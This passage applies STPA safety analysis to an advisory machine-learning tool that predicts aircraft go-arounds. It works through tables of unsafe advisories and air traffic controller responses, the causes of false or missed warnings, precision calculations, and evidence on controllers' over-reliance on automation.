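The analyst should consider the tool's authority first, because that alone can settle how to represent it. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002) reproduces Leveson's scheme of four ways to place a computer in a control loop. The computer may provide information and advice, interpret sensor data for the operator, issue commands while the operator makes some of the decisions, or take complete control under high-level direction. A computer that issues commands is a controller in STPA, whatever its display looks like. Daouk judged that most air traffic control automation of the time only informed, advised or interpreted. The go-around tool is also limited to these roles. The scheme groups information with advice, so it does not distinguish the tool's red marker from the advice "hold the departure".

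The type of output distinguishes the marker, which predicts what A will do, from the message, which selects a response for B. The kind of software that produces the output matters much less. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists agents built on large language models as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary computer programs. A simple rule that selects a response therefore warrants its own rows more than a sophisticated classifier that only predicts.

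How useful those rows are depends on the stage of design. While the developers can still change the threshold, the inputs and the wording, a table of the tool's responsibilities can lead directly to a better design. If they have not yet decided between a marker and a message, the analyst can draw a provisional box with the action "advise on B's departure" and revise it later. A tower considering a finished tool usually cannot change the classifier, but it can change its own procedures and training or decide not to buy. An information model may be enough for those decisions if the maker has analysed the tool's own behaviour.

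Finally, the analyst should find out who needs requirements from the analysis. Developers can do little with "the air traffic controller must not rely on a yellow marker". If they need requirements, even a simple alert may need its own rows, as one did in Abrecht and colleagues' helicopter study.

These considerations give a rule that the analyst can apply in order, stopping at the first case that fits:

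1. **The output can take effect without the air traffic controller.** Model the tool as an STPA controller of whatever it affects.
2. **The output names or ranks responses.** Model the tool as an STPA controller whose control action is "recommend", and note on the diagram that it has no authority.
3. **The output only describes or predicts, but the developers can still change the tool and need requirements for it.** Give the output its own rows, with the same note about authority.
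4. **None of these applies.** Draw an estimate of the present state as feedback and a prediction as other information.

"Hold the departure" falls under the second case at any stage of design. The SafeOPS marker would have fallen under the third case while the project was developing it, and would fall under the fourth for a tower that bought it as a finished product. For that tower, a detector that reported only that A had begun to climb would be feedback. The analyst should apply the rule again whenever the display or the procedures change, because a new message or a new duty to explain refusals could move the tool to a different case.

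### Combining feedback and control

The tool in the example has two outputs that fall under different cases, so the analyst may want a mixed model. In this model, the prediction is feedback about A, or other information if the analyst prefers, and the recommendation is a control action directed at the air traffic controller. Leveson's analysis of TCAS similarly separated traffic information from escape manoeuvres. The diagram has one box for the tool and two separately labelled arrows from it to the air traffic controller.

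The main advantage is that the analyst can consider what happens when the outputs do not match. The marker depends on the classifier alone, but the message also depends on B's flight strip. If the strip does not yet show that B is waiting, the marker can turn red with no message beside B's call sign. The air traffic controller might assume that the tool has taken B into account and found no reason to hold it. An analyst who had merged the two outputs into one arrow would probably miss this case, which needs its own requirement, such as a visible sign that the tool has no current data about B.

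The main risk is counting one problem more than once. In the example, the classifier's estimate for A was too low. That error produces one row in the third step, because the tool did not recommend a hold. It also produces two of the causes listed for B's clearance in the fourth step, one for the marker that stayed yellow and one for the message that never came. A team that judged risk by the number of entries would overrate this problem.

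Two teams might also write incompatible requirements, for instance that the marker must appear by four miles and the message by three, although one estimate triggers both. Worse, a reviewer might mistake the marker and the message for independent safeguards, although they share a classifier and both fail when it misses a go-around.

Under a rule from Thomas, if an unsafe control action results from another STPA controller's unsafe action, the analyst records the other controller's action in the third step and analyses it there. For the go-around tool, the analyst would explain the low estimate once, under the missing recommendation, and refer to that explanation from both entries about B's clearance. The analyst then needs separate explanations only for faults that affect one output, such as a display error that keeps the marker yellow or a late strip entry that suppresses the message.

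## Writing unsafe control actions when only a person can act

Once "hold the departure" has its own rows in the table of unsafe control actions, the analyst has to apply STPA's four types to an output with no direct physical effect. Unlike a brake command, which acts through the brakes, a recommendation can lead to a hazard only through the air traffic controller, who may refuse it. The analyst must therefore decide what to assume about the air traffic controller in the worst case.

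The most workable assumption is that the air traffic controller does exactly what a displayed message says, or relies on the absence of a message. An unsafe advisory is an output, or a missing output, that leads to a hazard if the controller behaves this way.

The worst case cannot also include an air traffic controller who ignores good advice, because every recommendation would then be unsafe. STPA already applies this limit to machines, where a correct brake command does not become unsafe because an actuator might fail to carry it out. The analyst records the actuator's failure in the fourth step. Likewise, good advice does not become unsafe when the air traffic controller refuses it. The clearance that follows may well be an unsafe control action, but it belongs in the air traffic controller's own table.

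Other analysts have applied the four types to outputs that are not commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) defines unsafe control actions as "control actions or feedback" that are unsafe in one of the four ways.

Three hazards are enough for the example of aircraft A, on final approach, and aircraft B, waiting to depart from the same runway:

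- **H1:** Two aircraft in the air are closer than the minimum separation.
- **H2:** An aircraft is landing on or taking off from an occupied runway.
- **H3:** An aircraft is braking without enough runway left to stop.

### Human review and the worst-case rule

An analysis should list bad advice as an unsafe control action even if an air traffic controller checks every recommendation. Developers may object that the check prevents harm, but it is a safeguard like the manual brakes in Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example. They list "does not brake during the landing roll" as an unsafe control action for the automatic brakes, although the crew can brake by hand through an independent system. The manual brakes may not work as intended or may not be enough, and engineers would want the automatic brakes to work properly in any case.

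The SafeOPS team took a different approach, because its risk model estimates how much a change raises or lowers risk. Abate and Humm describe a false go-around prediction that leads an air traffic controller to let traffic cross the runway in front of an aircraft that then lands. The controllers they consulted thought this very unlikely, since their training includes the rules "never base control on assumption" and "never clear a potential conflict". Abate and Humm also describe a prediction that prompts a controller to cancel a take-off already under way, and the aircraft then runs off the runway. The controllers called this a very abstract possibility, because an aborted take-off is harder to manage than two aircraft in the air.

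These opinions are plausible, and Abate and Humm reasonably conclude that the added risk is very low, but in STPA both cases stay in the table. The air traffic controllers were also predicting how they would behave with a tool that none of them had used in live traffic, and only two filled in the questionnaire that asked for ratings.

A drawback of the worst-case rule is that far-fetched rows appear beside likely ones. Harkleroad and colleagues point out that STPA does not directly help a team prioritise the requirements it produces. A team can use expert opinion to decide which rows to deal with first, but not to remove rows from the table.

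### The tool's table

Leveson and Thomas build each entry from five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazards. For a missed go-around, the source is the tool, the type is "does not provide", and the control action is "hold the departure". The context is that A is about to go around and B has no take-off clearance, and the link is to H1. The table below breaks down entries of the other types in the same way. Its last column refers to rows in the later table for the air traffic controller.

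| Row | Type | Unsafe advisory | Hazard | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Not provided | The tool does not show "hold the departure" when A is about to go around and B has no take-off clearance | H1 | P1 |
| T2 | Provided | The tool shows "hold the departure" when B is lined up on the runway and A is continuing to land | H2 | P3, P6 |
| T3 | Provided | The tool shows "hold the departure" when B is beside the runway, a vehicle is waiting to cross and A is continuing to land | H2 | P4 |
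| T4 | Too late | The tool shows "hold the departure" after B has begun its take-off roll | H3 | P5 |
| T5 | Lasts too long | The tool still shows "hold the departure" after A has landed and left the runway, when B has lined up and the next arrival is continuing to land | H2 | P3, P6 |
| T6 | Stops too soon | The tool removes "hold the departure" before the air traffic controller has read it, when A is about to go around and B has no take-off clearance | H1 | P1 |

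**Provided.** In T2, the classifier has predicted a go-around, but A is going to land. An air traffic controller who does only what the message says leaves B on the runway in A's path. In Beller and colleagues' simulation, when a false prediction appeared at four miles, the air traffic controllers held B and also sent A around, just as they did after a correct one. A lost its landing and the air traffic controller had to give one extra instruction, but no one was endangered. T2 stays in the table because those air traffic controllers worked out for themselves that they should send A around. They were also looking at a red marker, whereas the variant's message gives only half of the response, which an air traffic controller could mistake for all of it.

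A needless hold does not always require a row. When the false prediction came at six miles, the airport lost only one departure gap, which none of the three hazards covers. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an important entry with no matching hazard to consider whether one is missing, and they allow hazards that lead only to a loss of performance. A tower that counts lost capacity as a loss should therefore add a hazard and a row for this hold, while for other towers it is a nuisance and needs no row.

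T3 is unsafe for a different reason. Holding B beside the runway does no harm, but the message also implies that A will not need the runway.

This type also covers commands with the wrong amount or direction. "Hold the departure" has no amount, but it applies to the aircraft whose call sign it appears beside, so displaying it beside the wrong call sign would also be an unsafe advisory. A tool that recommended turns would need further rows for turns that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

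**Too early or too late.** T4 should be impossible in the variant, which shows the message only when B has no take-off clearance. But the air traffic controller may update the flight strip some time after speaking the clearance. In the simulation, the prediction at two miles came about 19 seconds after B's clearance. If the controller has not updated the strip by then, the message appears when B is probably already rolling. The table has no row for advice that comes too early, which in this example only delays B.

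The duration type applies only to an output that continues over time. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also requires it only for continuous control actions. A message on a screen is continuous, and so is the SafeOPS marker, which according to Humm and Abate returns to its original colour after the missed approach. A single chime is not continuous, so it would not need T5 or T6.

Leveson and Thomas show that an analyst can also split a continuing action into two momentary ones, such as "start braking" and "stop braking". Here, the two actions would be "show the message" and "remove the message". T5 would become removing the message too late, and T6 removing it too early. Both versions cover the same problems, so the team should use only one, to avoid listing each problem twice.

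T6 could occur without any fault. If the classifier's next estimate falls below the threshold, the message disappears less than a minute after it appeared. It could disappear sooner if the tool lost A's broadcast.

### What belongs in the context

The context must state the actual conditions, not what anyone believes about them. T2 therefore uses "A is continuing to land" instead of "when the tool wrongly predicts a go-around". A wrong prediction is one possible cause of the unsafe control action, and an analyst who wrote it into the row would be less likely to look for others.

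The condition "about to go around" is awkward because it describes the future, which nobody in the tower can check. The analyst can still write it, because a row describes behaviour to prevent, whether or not anyone could have recognised the situation at the time. But no classifier can fully meet the resulting constraint, so developers may find it more useful to have an extra row whose condition exists at the moment of the prediction, such as "when A is too high and too fast to land within its operator's limits". Engineers can test for that condition, although it covers only some go-arounds.

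T6 follows the rule even though it mentions whether the air traffic controller has read the message. In the tool's control loop, the air traffic controller is the controlled process, and having read a message is a state of that process, just as being lined up is a state of B. What the air traffic controller concluded from the message is a belief, which the analyst should leave for the fourth step.

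### The air traffic controller's table

The second table covers the clearances and instructions that reach aircraft and vehicles. The context includes what the tool was displaying at the time. The last column gives the unsafe advisories that can come before the control action in each row, and "none" means the tool gave good advice.

| Row | Type | Unsafe control action of the air traffic controller | Hazard | Can follow |
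|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Provided | Clears B for take-off when A is about to go around and no advice is on display | H1 | T1, T6 |
| P2 | Provided | Clears B for take-off when A is about to go around and "hold the departure" is on display | H1 | None |
| P3 | Not provided | Does not instruct the arriving aircraft to go around when it is continuing to land, B is on the runway without take-off clearance and "hold the departure" is on display | H2 | T2, T5 |
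| P4 | Provided | Clears a vehicle to cross the runway when A is continuing to land and "hold the departure" is on display | H2 | T3 |
| P5 | Provided | Instructs B to stop when B is rolling too fast to stop on the remaining runway and "hold the departure" is on display | H3 | T4, or none |
| P6 | Too late | Instructs the arriving aircraft to go around only when it is about to touch down, B is on the runway and "hold the departure" is on display | H2 | T2, T5 |
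| P7 | Wrong order | Clears B for take-off before A, which is going around, has turned away from the runway heading, after holding B as advised | H1 | None |

The types do not match across the two tables. An air traffic controller holds a departure mainly by not clearing it, so advice to hold tends to lead to a missing control action, as in T2 and P3. Missing advice tends to lead to a control action that the controller provides, as in T1 and P1. An analyst who looked for the effects of each tool row only under the same type would miss both links.

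The analyst can check whether the advice is context by deleting the words about the display, after which the row should still describe a hazard. P1 passes because clearing B ahead of a go-around is dangerous whatever the screen shows. The rows mention the display because P1 and P2 need different remedies. Better predictions could prevent P1, but not P2, where the right message was already on the screen. "Clears B because the tool gave no warning" would not work as a context because it states a cause.

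P7 starts from good advice, "hold the departure", which does not specify when to end the hold. In the simulation, the air traffic controllers ended it only once A had turned away from the runway heading. An air traffic controller who followed the advice but cleared B slightly too soon could put both aircraft on the same heading.

The second table has no duration rows because clearances and instructions are momentary. Leveson and Thomas enter "N/A" in the duration column for a crew that switches off the brake computer. If the computer stays off too long, they record this under the command to switch it on again. Similarly, if B waits too long on the runway, the analyst can record a late take-off clearance.

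### Crossing the advice with the response

The grid below shows what happens when the controller responds badly to good advice, which neither table shows at a glance. It covers the case in which B is lined up without take-off clearance. Advice is safe if "hold the departure" appears when A is about to go around, and unsafe if the same message appears when A is continuing to land. In the bottom row, A is about to go around and no message appears. To "follow" a missing message is to treat its absence as a reason to clear B, and to "refuse" it is to hold B on other evidence.

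| | Followed | Refused | Altered | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe advice** | Hazard only if late: the air traffic controller stops B during a fast take-off roll (H3) | Hazard: B takes off ahead of the go-around (H1) | Possible hazard: B takes off with a height limit, which may not keep the aircraft apart (H1) | Hazard: B takes off ahead of the go-around (H1) |
| **Unsafe advice** | Hazard: B stays on the runway while A lands (H2) | Hazard only if late: B is still on the runway when A lands (H2) | Possible hazard: the air traffic controller sends A around, then clears B too soon (H1) | No hazard: B takes off and A lands behind it |
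| **No advice** | Hazard: B takes off ahead of the go-around (H1) | Hazard only if late: the air traffic controller notices A's speed after clearing B, and stops B (H3) | Possible hazard: B takes off with a height limit as a precaution, which may not be enough (H1) | Hazard: B takes off ahead of the go-around, as it would without the tool (H1) |

Five cells in the grid lead to a hazard without any further condition, and only one of them contains unsafe advice. A test programme that checked only whether the tool's messages were right would cover a small part of the grid. These counts don't measure how likely the events in each cell are.

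The top left cell, safe advice followed too late, depends on a short interval. If the message appears when A is four miles out, and the air traffic controller would normally clear B with A at 2.7 miles, the controller has about 35 seconds to follow the advice by withholding the clearance. A controller who first reads the message after that can follow it only by stopping B. This may be safe at low speed, although Abate and Humm note that the brakes often overheat even then, which can cause a long delay or a fire. At high speed, B may not be able to stop on the runway. The message was right when it appeared, but following it becomes more dangerous the longer B has been rolling. In the second table, this is P5 with "none" in the last column.

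An air traffic controller can also refuse unsafe advice too late. In the simulation, B lifted off a little less than 48 seconds after its clearance, and A would have reached the runway about 72 seconds after that clearance. The controller could therefore spend roughly 25 seconds deciding whether to believe the message. After that, clearing B would leave it on the runway when A arrived, so it would be better to send A around, even though the prediction was false.

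The fourth step covers why an air traffic controller would follow, refuse or overlook a message. The grid only shows which responses need an explanation.

### Whether missing advice is unsafe

Developers are most likely to dispute row T1. Towers handled go-arounds safely for decades without predictions, so a go-around that the tool misses seems to leave everyone no worse off than before, as Beller and colleagues assumed. Air traffic controllers seem to agree. According to CORDIS, the early research found that they would accept a tool that missed some go-arounds, provided that its predictions carried 90 per cent confidence. Since the classifier misses most go-arounds by design, T1 would describe the tool's normal behaviour, and a hazard table that lists normal behaviour as unsafe may not seem very informative.

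More generally, Harkleroad and colleagues found no demonstration that STPA could separate the requirements introduced by a change from those that existed before it. T1 has this problem because it mixes an old danger, a go-around behind a departure, with a new one, that people may come to rely on the tool.

There is a good case for counting a missed prediction as an unsafe control action, because the definition refers to hazards, not to a comparison with the past. Aircraft landed safely before automatic brakes existed, yet Leveson and Thomas list the failure to brake automatically as unsafe. The tool may also change how controllers work. Abate and Humm accept that the absence of a prediction could make an air traffic controller more confident that an aircraft will land, and so less ready with an alternative plan. All five controllers they asked said they would always prepare for an unpredicted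 go-around, and two of them rated the chance that the tool would mislead them at 1 and 2 on a scale of 7. But people tend to relax their habits after months of use, which an interview cannot reproduce. A tower with the tool might also change its procedures, for instance by fitting departures into smaller gaps, which would make an unpredicted go-around more dangerous than before.

The analyst should keep T1 and record beside it whether the hazard existed before the tool. The hazard in T1 did, but the one in T2 did not, because without the message nobody would have held B on the runway in front of an aircraft that was about to land normally. Abate and Humm likewise describe the runway conflict behind T3 as one that would not have existed without the tool. With this extra column, an authority assessing the change can distinguish existing hazards from those the tool introduces, which Harkleroad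 and colleagues found lacking. T1 can then have two versions, one for a tower that works as it did before and a more urgent one for a tower that has reduced its spacing.

### Whether silence counts as advice

If no message appears beside B's call sign, the air traffic controller may take the blank space to mean "no need to hold". Some analysts would therefore treat silence as a second piece of advice and give it its own rows under "provided". Abate and Humm come close to this view when they describe inflated confidence as a misuse of an "absence" of information. The blank space is also where a warning would appear, so it may well influence people more than having no tool would.

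The argument against writing rows for silence is that the designers never gave silence a meaning, and it could mean too many things. The tool may have estimated a low probability, may lack data, or may be off. Such rows would also duplicate T1, since showing nothing is the same event as failing to show "hold the departure". And because the display is silent nearly all day, the analyst could write such a row for almost any moment.

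To decide whether the tool is providing something, the analyst can imagine switching it off. If the display would look the same, the tool's silence is not an output, and the analyst records it once, as missing advice. The yellow marker counts as silence because yellow is the ordinary colour of an arriving aircraft. If the display would look different, the tool is providing something. A green marker or the words "no go-around expected" would disappear, so they need rows under "provided", such as "shows 'no go-around expected' when A is about to go around". Designers who add a signal to show that the tool is working should word it carefully, because they may unintentionally turn a silence into advice.

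### Whether four types are enough

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types are complete, and their reasoning is easy to reconstruct for an on-off command. At any moment the STPA controller is either giving the command or not, and either can be wrong. If giving it is right in principle, it can still start or end at the wrong time. An on-off command can't go wrong in any other way. Errors in the content of a more complex command, such as its amount or direction, count as a subcategory of providing it.

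Other lists use different categories. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning systems, lists "incorrect" control actions alongside those that are absent, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped prematurely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA together with SHARD, a method that follows the flow of information through a computer system. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value, the last of which covers information with the wrong content. STPA has no separate type for wrong content, but it does cover duration, for which SHARD has no guide word.

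These lists do not refute the claim of completeness, because STPA covers wrong content under "provided", but they suggest that analysts can easily overlook it there. Advice consists almost entirely of content, so an analyst working through "provided" should consider the action the advice names, the aircraft it is attached to and anything it leaves out. The claim of completeness also applies only to the types of unsafe control action. An analyst with a complete set of types may still miss some contexts, and identifying contexts is most of the work.

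The best candidate for a fifth type of unsafe control action is advice that is correct but misleading. Leveson and Thomas treat misleading sensor reports, such as a wheel speed of zero when the wheels are locked, as causes in the fourth step, not as a type. For a tool with its own rows, there are two cases to separate.

If B is lined up and the tool shows "hold the departure", wake turbulence from an earlier departure may give the air traffic controller good reason to hold B. The advice is then correct but incomplete, because A now needs an instruction to go around and the message does not mention it. The controller may take the message for the full solution. This fits Leveson and Thomas's subcategory of an insufficient control action, with the context that B is on the runway and A is continuing to land. The row is again T2, although the advice about B was correct. Different wording in the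 message could prevent this.

In the other case, the wording is adequate but the air traffic controller misreads it. A message such as "go-around likely, 90%" is correct if nine in ten such approaches end in a go-around, but an air traffic controller may still treat the go-around as certain. Prohibiting the message in a table of the tool's outputs would not be useful. The misreading belongs in the fourth step, as a cause of whatever clearance the air traffic controller then issues.

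Neither case needs a fifth type of unsafe control action. The main risk is that an analyst will mark correct advice as safe without considering its context. Adding one question under "provided" is enough to prevent that: "In what context would this advice lead to a hazard even though it is correct?"

### Unsafe combinations and STPA-Teaming

Both tables cover one STPA controller at a time, but the hazard in the example comes from two actions that are each safe alone. Clearing B is safe if A lands, and going around is safe if B has not taken off. Analysts can look for such combinations directly with an extension called STPA-Teaming. Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, designed it to find gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority among several STPA controllers.

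Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, illustrate the systematic search with two STPA controllers that can each give the same two control actions. That makes four yes-or-no choices, so there are 16 combinations. For each combination, the analyst looks for a context in which it leads to a hazard. The analyst also goes through the orders in which actions can start and end, such as one STPA controller starting its action before the other has finished. The number of combinations doubles with each added choice, so three STPA controllers with three actions each would have 512. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps this manageable by working at a more abstract level, and it automates part of the search.

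The analyst then explains how each unsafe combination could arise, using nine features of collaboration as prompts. These include shared authority, the transfer of authority, and "cognitive alignment", which concerns how well the STPA controllers' models of the situation agree.

In the tower, the air traffic controller and A's crew each have one choice that matters when B is lined up, which gives four combinations:

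| | A's crew lands | A's crew goes around |
|---|---|---|
| **The air traffic controller clears B** | Safe: B takes off first | Hazard: both aircraft are climbing (H1) |
| **The air traffic controller keeps B on the runway** | Hazard: A lands on an occupied runway (H2) | Safe: A climbs away while B waits |

The table shows that the safety of the air traffic controller's choice depends on whether it fits the crew's. The order of the two choices also matters. In the simulation without a prediction, the controller cleared B about 48 seconds before A broke off its landing. If A had broken off first, the controller could have kept B on the ground.

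Adding the tool as a third member of the team doubles the table to eight combinations, because the message is either on display or not. The message does not change which combinations are hazardous, because that depends on what the two aircraft do, and the message does not move either of them. Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applies STPA-Teaming to aircraft that must coordinate to maintain a laser link, and describes it as an extension for several controllers that share control over a physical process. An advisory-only tool does not share that control. The two linked tables suit it better, because they show how its message could influence the air traffic controller's choice.

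STPA-Teaming is more promising for analysing the people around the tool. The tower and a neighbouring sector both direct an aircraft that goes around, and they have to transfer authority over it within a minute or two. The method's causal prompts may also help with the tool. The variant's record that B has no clearance, when the air traffic controller has just given one, is a clear case of poor alignment. Kopeikin reports that the method found causal factors in a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case study by the method's developer.

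If engineers let the tool send "hold position" to B directly, its message could contradict a take-off clearance the air traffic controller had just given, and the analyst would need to check all eight combinations.

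## Finding the causes of unsafe advice and of unsafe responses to it

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst works out why each row of the tables might happen. Two rows serve as examples here, one in which an air traffic controller follows bad advice and one in which an air traffic controller refuses good advice. In row T2, the tool shows "hold the departure" when aircraft B is lined up on the runway and aircraft A is continuing to land. If the air traffic controller follows the advice and does nothing else, A lands on an occupied runway. In row P2, A really is about to go around and the tool shows the same message, but the air traffic controller clears B for take-off, and both aircraft climb from the same runway.

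### Two rows and four classes of scenario

Thomas's method sorts scenarios into four classes, which Harrington also uses. Each scenario specifies the input and output of one part of the control loop, so the analyst only has to explain why they differ. In class 1, the STPA controller acts unsafely despite correct input. In class 2, it acts unsafely because its input did not adequately show the real situation. In class 3, the controller acts safely, but a fault on the way to the controlled process has the same effect as the unsafe action. In class 4, the controller also acts safely, but the process behaves as if it had received the unsafe action.

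| Class | T2: the tool advises a hold while A is landing | P2: the air traffic controller clears B despite good advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe decision | The tool's data showed that A was on course to land, but the tool advised a hold. | The message and the radar screen both pointed to a go-around, but the air traffic controller cleared B. |
| 2. Inadequate input | A was going to land, but the tool's data did not show this. | A was about to go around, but the air traffic controller could not make out the message among other alerts. |
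| 3. Fault on the way | The tool advised a hold for another departure, and the display put the message beside B. | The air traffic controller did not clear B, but B's crew took another aircraft's clearance for their own. |
| 4. Unsafe process | No message appeared, but the air traffic controller kept B on the runway because of wake turbulence. | B's crew received no clearance but took off. |

Better predictions would not prevent anything in the bottom half of this table. In the top half, classes 1 and 2 are hard to tell apart for a prediction. Suppose A is too fast at four miles and the crew slows down in time to land. If the tool's data already showed A slowing, the classifier misjudged adequate input, and developers may be able to train a better one. If the crew had only just begun to correct the speed, no classifier with the same inputs could have predicted the landing, and the tool needs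 other data.

Thomas has the analyst look for causes twice, first assuming that something failed and then assuming that everything worked as specified. The second search usually matters more for a learned tool, because a classifier can give a false warning without any fault. Thomas says the analyst may need answers from specialists, who in this case are the people who trained the classifier. He concedes that the method has more rules than the older search and takes longer to teach, but a team can easily check whether it has skipped a class of causes.

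### How often the warnings are right

Humm and Abate report the accuracy of the first SafeOPS model, from 2022, which made its prediction when an aircraft was four nautical miles from the runway. The developers tried nine models on a data set with 32 inputs and chose one based on gradient boosting, in which many small decision trees each correct the errors of the trees before them.

| | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
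|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by a go-around (precision) | 90% | 91% |
| Go-arounds preceded by a warning (recall) | 43% | 21% |
| Landings preceded by a false warning | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Correct warnings in 10,000 approaches | 14 or 15 | 7 or 8 |
| False warnings in 10,000 approaches | 2 | 1 |
| Missed go-arounds in 10,000 approaches | 20 or 21 | 27 or 28 |

The last three rows assume 35 go-arounds in 10,000 approaches, the rate in the data for both airports. At Airport 1, 99.8 per cent of approaches without a warning ended in a landing, only slightly more than the 99.65 per cent for all approaches.

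An invented example shows what happens when a tool is less selective. Of 1,000 approaches, three end in a go-around, and the tool detects two of them. It also gives a false warning for 1 per cent of the 997 landings, which is about ten. The air traffic controllers therefore receive 12 warnings, of which two are right. In general, if *p* is the share of approaches that end in a go-around, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

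precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is 0.003, *r* is two thirds and *f* is 0.01, which gives a precision of about 17 per cent. The tool catches most go-arounds and classifies 99 per cent of landings correctly, but five out of six warnings are false because landings outnumber go-arounds by more than 300 to one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent for half the warnings to be right, and to about 0.02 per cent, or one false warning in roughly 4,500 landings, for 90 per cent to be right. The SafeOPS model achieved a rate that low, but it missed most go-arounds.

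T2 could happen often with the invented tool. If B were lined up every time, a controller who followed each false warning safely, by also sending A around, would order ten needless go-arounds in 1,000 approaches. Without the tool, there would be three go-arounds in total in the same 1,000 approaches.

With the SafeOPS model, T2 would be rare, but air traffic controllers would also have little experience of the tool. A controller who handled 100 arrivals a shift at Airport 2 would receive about nine warnings in 100 shifts, one of them false. That is too few to judge the tool's reliability, because a tool that was right only 70 per cent of the time would still get at least eight of nine warnings right about one time in five.

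### Causes particular to a learned tool

Thomas's general diagram of a control loop includes flaws in creation, process changes, and incorrect modification or adaptation among the possible reasons for a bad decision. He wrote these for any STPA controller, but they suit a classifier well. The examples below are invented, except where they describe SafeOPS.

Rare events are hard for a classifier to learn, because its records may contain very few go-arounds of any particular kind. Suppose the records contain six approaches by one unusual aircraft type in a strong crosswind, four of which ended in a go-around. The classifier may treat that combination as a strong warning sign, although the four could easily be a coincidence. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because the test records also contain few such cases. In a test on 10,000 approaches with 15 correct warnings and two false ones, one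 more false warning would lower the measured precision from 88 to 83 per cent.

Missing inputs can make accurate data misleading. The SafeOPS model received an aircraft's broadcasts roughly every ten seconds, during which an aircraft at 140 knots travels about 700 metres. Airport weather reports came only every 20 minutes. Humm and Abate explain that the aircraft's own recorder holds better data, but a tower cannot get them in real time. They suggest that multilateration, which locates an aircraft from the times at which its signals reach several receivers, could provide more frequent positions. None of these sources would show the crew's intentions, so a crew that has noticed its excess speed and decided to continue may for a while look the same in the data as one that is about to abandon the landing.

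A change in procedures or traffic can make a good classifier worse. Suppose an airport starts asking arrivals to keep their speed up until four miles from the runway, to make room for more of them. In the records used to train the classifier, aircraft that were fast at that point often went around. Now nearly all such aircraft slow down and land, but the classifier still treats their speed as a warning sign, so it gives more false warnings. Having the tool could also lead the tower to reduce the gaps between aircraft, which would be a similar change.

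Badly calibrated probabilities affect both the warning threshold and any percentage on the display. A classifier is well calibrated if about 70 in 100 of the approaches it rates at 70 per cent end in a go-around, and likewise for other ratings. Developers sometimes train on equal numbers of go-arounds and landings because go-arounds are rare and the classifier might otherwise learn always to predict landings. If they do not then correct the output, the go-around probabilities will be far too high. When the true rate is three in 1,000, a rating of 90 per cent from such a classifier means a probability of only about 2.6 per cent. A developer who set the threshold at 90 per cent, expecting nine in ten warnings to be correct, would get many false ones.

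Ratings can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the conditions that matter. A rating of 70 per cent might correspond to an actual frequency of 80 per cent in calm weather and 40 per cent in gusts. An analyst looking for the causes of T2 should therefore ask for calibration results by weather, runway and distance, as far as the number of go-arounds allows.

Installing a new version can cause problems even if it is more accurate. If its ratings are higher than the old version's and nobody raises the threshold, more markers turn red. The new version may also make different mistakes. Air traffic controllers who have learned that the tool is unreliable in gusty wind may keep distrusting it in gusts after the developers have fixed the problem, and trust it in calm weather, where it now gives more false warnings. The display looks the same, so nothing prompts them to revise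 their beliefs about the tool.

The hardest cause to detect is that air traffic controllers who act on warnings change the records used to train the next version. In the invented example, ten of the 12 warnings were false. Suppose B was lined up in five of those ten cases and the controller sent A around each time. The records would then contain eight go-arounds, seven of them after warnings, so the tool would appear to be right in 58 per cent of its warnings instead of 17 per cent. Five of the eight would have been landings without the tool, and a classifier trained on these records would learn to repeat the false warnings.

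Developers can label the go-arounds that an air traffic controller ordered and leave them out of the training data. But this also removes cases in which the crew would have gone around anyway, including some that the tool predicted correctly. A useful warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if it leads the controller to query A's speed, and the crew then slows down and lands.

Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, propose that AI systems should learn from operators' corrections. This would need great care for a go-around tool. An air traffic controller who clears B despite a warning is giving an opinion about A, and nobody knows yet whether it is right. If developers treated the clearance as a correction, they would teach the tool to agree with controllers, even those who wrongly reject its advice.

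### Following bad advice

For T2 to end in a hazard, the air traffic controller has to keep B on the runway and also fail to send A around. The false prediction explains both parts of this unsafe response. The message implies that A will break off its landing anyway, so telling it to may seem unnecessary, even to an air traffic controller watching it approach an occupied runway. The air traffic controller may wait for the crew to report the go-around, knowing that such reports come late, and A's steady descent does not prove the prediction wrong until A is close to the runway.

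An air traffic controller is more likely to reason this way if they trust the tool too much. Pham and colleagues describe over-reliance and under-use as two results of miscalibrated trust, which is trust that does not match how well a system performs. Their paper is a concept paper, so the evidence has to come from experiments, most of which used tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft en route.

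Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two early experiments with experienced air traffic controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for decisions about separation, and provided an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict with the aid than without it. This result is evidence against the assumption that a missed warning leaves people no worse off than having no tool. It concerns a single conflict in a concept of operations unlike that of today's towers, so it shows that over-reliance can occur but not how often a go-around tool would cause it.

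That experiment is more relevant to a missing warning than to T2, where the tool recommends an action. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) provides some evidence on recommendations. In Westin's largest experiment, 16 air traffic controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. If tower controllers behave the same way, they would check "hold the departure" least carefully when the runway is busiest. But all the advice in the experiment resolved the conflict, so accepting it quickly was not a mistake, and the result does not show whether busy controllers would have accepted bad advice.

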